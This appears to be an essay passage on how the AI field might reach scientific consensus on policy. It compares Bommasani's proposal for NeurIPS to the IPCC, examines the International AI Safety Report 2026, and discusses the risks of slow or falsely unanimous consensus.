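Climate scientists have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations set up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani, 2025) argued that the AI field had ways to produce and summarise evidence, but no established process for reaching agreement about it. The paper proposed that NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, provide one.

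Bommasani proposed trying a standing working group that would meet throughout the year, conference papers aimed at building consensus, and conference debates with a survey of researchers before and after. He suggested starting with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether the amount of computing used in training, which Biden's executive order had relied on, is a good measure of danger.

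He took several lessons from the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who seek agreement by discussing the evidence rather than voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and record the dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

Bringing the same people into one room adds no independent opinions, and it may leave fewer if junior researchers defer to famous ones. A consensus body would help more with Miller's other conditions. It could make researchers define their terms, show where their evidence overlaps, and ask for tests that nobody has run. However, NeurIPS would have trouble with social diversity. Bommasani acknowledges that industry is prominent among its attendees, leaders and funders, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could deal with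 this.

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an IPCC report on AI. Its second edition came out on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the experts had full discretion over the content.

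The wide range of nominating countries adds diversity, but the British government commissioned the report and the UK's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, had signed both of the 2023 warnings. The report's main purpose is to summarise evidence, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. Agreement among a hundred contributors who drew on the same 1,451 references is also much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent witnesses, but readers can look up the references and judge them.

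### Too late, or too united

A 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that agreement may come too slowly. It compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours, even though some rumours are true. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity. Scientists took about eighty years to reach a rough consensus, and the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990.

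Researchers studying AI have much less time. In 2025 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI, which ruined the experiment.

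The essay nevertheless defends strict rules of evidence. Its writer worries about extinction, but expects looser rules would lead to policies such as vaccine bans more often than to sensible AI laws. The writer also thinks consensus could come faster than it did for climate change, because every new model provides more to study. That is plausible for questions about how models behave, but studying current models helps less with a danger that only much more capable systems would pose. Arrhenius is also a favourable example, since most people have forgotten the speculations of 1896 that came to nothing.

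An official consensus can also form without real agreement. Miller describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about what doses were safe, but hid their disagreement from the public. According to the philosopher John Beatty, whose account Miller uses, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. Once such a report exists, a dissenter has to contradict an institution as well as some colleagues, as the aerosol researchers found with the World Health Organization.

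Bommasani reports a related criticism that IPCC authors tend to focus on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and give too little space to extreme ones. This would be a worse fault in a report on AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Suppose a committee is so anxious to agree that it would issue a unanimous warning 90% of the time if a danger were real and 85% of the time if it were not. A reader who thought the danger 20% likely before the warning should raise that estimate only to 21%. If the members instead wrote down their estimates and reasons before they met, and published them with the report, readers could see how much the members had disagreed and whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind.
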